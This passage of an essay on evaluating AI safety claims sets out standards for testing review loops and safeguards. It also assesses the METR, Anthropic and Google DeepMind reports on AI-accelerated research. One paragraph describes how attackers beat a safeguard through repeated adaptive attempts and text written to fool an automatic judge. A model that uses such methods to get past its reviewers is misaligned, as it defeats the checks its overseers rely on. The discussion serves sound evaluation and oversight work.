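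Part of the evidence was an internal survey on how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a no. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

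### Minimum standards

The table extends the checklists to safety claims. Its last column shows whether each item is a requirement set by Kamoi and colleagues, advice published elsewhere, or an inference from the experiments in earlier sections.

| Standard | Reason | What failure looks like | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Each claim needs its own comparison | A gain over a first draft, presented as proof of a safe product | Checklist |
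| Use only information available in real use | Nobody has the answer key after release | A loop that stops when the answer matches the key | Checklist |
| Make the first attempt strong | The gain may otherwise come from better instructions | Safety rules that appear only in the review prompt | Checklist |
| Match the cost | Extra attempts can raise accuracy by themselves | Seven model calls compared with one | Checklist |
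| Report repairs and breakages separately | A small net change can hide large losses | Two accuracy figures and no counts of changed answers | Inference |
| Use a judge that did not guide the revision | A loop can learn what its own judge overrates | One model that writes, criticises and scores | Published advice, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* |
| Test on held-out tasks | Selection rewards luck and shortcuts | A search and a final score that use the same tasks | Published advice, *Bad Genius* |
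| Repeat the runs | A single run may owe its score to chance | One score without a measure of spread | Published advice, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Release the outputs | Other people can find faults that scores conceal | Scores without transcripts | Inference |

Evaluators don't need a strong first attempt or a competing method with the same budget to support a claim about capability alone, because such a claim doesn't concern what caused the result. They should instead report how performance changes as users increase the budget. They should also use enough runs and tasks to detect the smallest effect that would change a decision.

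Releasing outputs lets researchers check what produced a score. Mirzaei needed the logs to discover that one model had never used the reflection step that seemed to explain its score. Some outputs, such as working cyberattacks, are too dangerous to publish. A developer can show these to an outside evaluator instead, but readers then have to trust the evaluator.

### What average accuracy leaves out

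A safeguard can meet every standard in the table and still miss the errors that matter most. If 50 of 10,000 replies are dangerous, a review can let 30 of them through and still be right 99.7% of the time. Developers should define serious errors before the test and report the share that the review misses.

Even a review that catches every dangerous reply needs to be tested on enough of them. If it catches all 50 in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 dangerous replies without a miss.

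Those calculations assume that the test cases resemble those in actual use, but attackers choose their inputs. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will get through. Attackers who learn from each failure should do better. They can also write text aimed at the reviewer, as Zheng and colleagues did to fool an automatic judge. In a demanding test, skilled testers would therefore see the review prompt and be allowed many attempts.

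Ordinary users can also use a model in ways the test didn't cover, for example by switching languages or continuing a conversation for much longer. A review threshold that suits short English questions may flag too much or too little in other settings, so testers should count missed errors separately for each major change of setting. The test should include harms that the prompt doesn't name, since a model can follow an instruction to be harmless without being able to recognise harm.

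Claims about self-improvement also raise the question of whether the gain lasts and whether it compounds. To test whether it lasts, evaluators can freeze the improved system and retest it later on new tasks. An improvement compounds if each round makes the next one more productive. Successive gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 points do not compound, even though the total keeps rising. Gains also shrank in the self-training that Qi and colleagues tested on logic puzzles, with almost none after the second round.

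A direct test of compounding would give the original system and the improved one the same harness to improve and the same budget. If the improved system doesn't produce a better harness than the original system does, it may have become better at its tasks without becoming better at making improvements.

Designers of early self-modifying programs faced the same questions. Ren and colleagues describe the success-story algorithm, developed by Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues in the 1990s, which undid a program's changes to itself when they did not lead to a lasting acceleration in reward. They also describe EURISKO, an early 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. An audit should count such interventions, because a system that needs a person to reject its bad changes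 is not improving by itself.

### Three statements about AI-accelerated research

In late 2026, Google DeepMind, METR and Anthropic each reported on whether AI was already speeding up AI research. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to the news site Decrypt's account of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In November, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then declared in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

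| | METR on Anthropic | Anthropic's filing | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | About twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks | At least twice the earlier pace, observed or expected | No significant speed-up |
| Comparison | Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | Its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | Its own earlier trend |
| Who judged | An outside evaluator | The company | The company |
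| Public evidence | A benchmark analysis, with most of the more informative evidence redacted | A statement of what the company expects | A steady capability index and figures on who writes the code |

All three compare a company with its own past, and none has a control group that worked without AI. Staff numbers, compute and research methods also changed over the same period, so a faster pace alone doesn't show that AI caused the speedup.

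### What METR measured at Anthropic

The benchmark part of METR's estimate uses an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the interval covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR considered that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

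The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise just as a weak first prompt exaggerates the benefit of revision. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would cast less doubt on the higher figure.

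Including unreleased models makes a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the Claude Mythos model followed by progress at the old pace. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to defend. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

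AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are relatively easy to grade. Progress could be slower in choosing which experiment to run next, which is much harder to grade.

METR does well on the independence standard. It took no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models, and it controlled its own methods and conclusions. But it worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

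The assessment falls well short on released evidence. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. A second outside team could study the same material without knowing METR's conclusions and publish only its estimate. That would test METR's judgement without revealing the redacted information.

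### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the added 1.0. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

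Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The argument concerns the compute that researchers use to test ideas. When AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

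Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute. Progress then doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised it by 46%, and the extra compute alone by 37%. Each way of imagining the company without AI gives a different share of the added pace:

- AI's share is 46% if the analyst counts only what the extra labour would have achieved with the old compute.
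- It is 63% if the analyst removes AI but leaves the company with its new compute.
- It is 100% if the company bought the compute only because AI had made it worth having.

The second figure is the most useful for predicting what would happen if researchers lost access to AI tools tomorrow. An assessment that gives a percentage should therefore describe the scenario without AI on which the percentage is based.

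The same issue affects estimates of how much faster individual researchers have become. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works for METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that doubling overall progress requires software progress to be two to three times as fast. If labour and research compute matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much effective labour, the square of the software speedup. She raises the estimate to about ten because ideas become harder to find as research advances.

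Cotra points out that this is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported. But if research compute has also doubled relative to its earlier trend, her formula requires only half as much extra labour, and the match looks less impressive. The staff figure is also weak evidence because it came from informal emoji polls, and METR had warned in its earlier review that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

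Faster coding is a poor measure too. If a researcher spends half their time on other work, and each project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double their output. A commenter makes this point in a discussion of a post by Kwa about Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic could run a better comparison by giving each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the other teams get it. All teams would get the same research compute, and outside judges would assess their results without knowing which teams had the model. This would measure only the short-term effect of the newest model, but it would include a real comparison group.

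### Anthropic's threshold

According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for dramatic acceleration. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause, which is a much lower standard than proof. The first condition is stricter than METR's comparison in one respect, because METR's baseline was a whole period that may have included a slow stretch. Cotra still concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

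The company's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

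Reasonable choices of analysis move the estimated speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9, so no available method can distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of two. Saying that the speed-up is "not yet" two therefore gives more reassurance than the evidence supports. A company with a numerical threshold should decide in advance how sure it must be that it is still below that threshold.

In early November, Anthropic still said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. The policy allows expectations to count. Outsiders can't check an expectation, but they could check a dated forecast of index scores once the next models exist.

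### Google DeepMind's negative result

Google DeepMind's report needs the same scrutiny as a paper claiming that self-correction fails. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google credited the higher score to more compute and organisational investment.

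A steady index does not show that AI contributed nothing. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, and AI could have kept it steady. Google would need to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and state the smallest speed-up its index could have detected. Google's explanation of the Argon score also needs evidence, because attributing the score to compute and investment is a causal claim, just as attributing it to AI would be.

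The company's public account soon changed. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese news report from the end of November, attributes Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, citing DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu. The two accounts may cover different models or define self-improvement differently. Someone can call any AI help with the next model self-improvement, even if the overall pace hasn't changed. Researchers can't properly test either account until the company says which definition it is using and what period it covers.

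### Acting before the evidence is complete

Waiting until every standard is met could take too long. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Measurement may also get worse as the stakes rise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

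A simple calculation shows why uncertain evidence can justify action. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

If a measure costs $10 million and would prevent half of a $10 billion loss, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 0.2%. On this view, requiring the certainty of a good experiment before taking any precaution demands far too much evidence.

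The main reply is that if the possible loss is large enough, almost any measure passes this test. The calculation then helps little in choosing between measures, and how much of the loss each would prevent depends on causes still in dispute. Rules that limit research compute become more attractive if such compute drives much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, but they might achieve less than expected if AI labour matters more. The forecast is also fragile, because it extrapolates from about a year of data for one company whose measured acceleration ranges from slight to nearly threefold.

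This reply is strongest against measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. It is much weaker against measures that would improve the evidence, such as a second outside assessment or giving Congress the unredacted report, which Mowshowitz suggests Congress should demand. It also does not support relaxing existing precautions, because a developer who wants to replace human review with a model's self-review is making a safety claim and should have to meet the full standards first.
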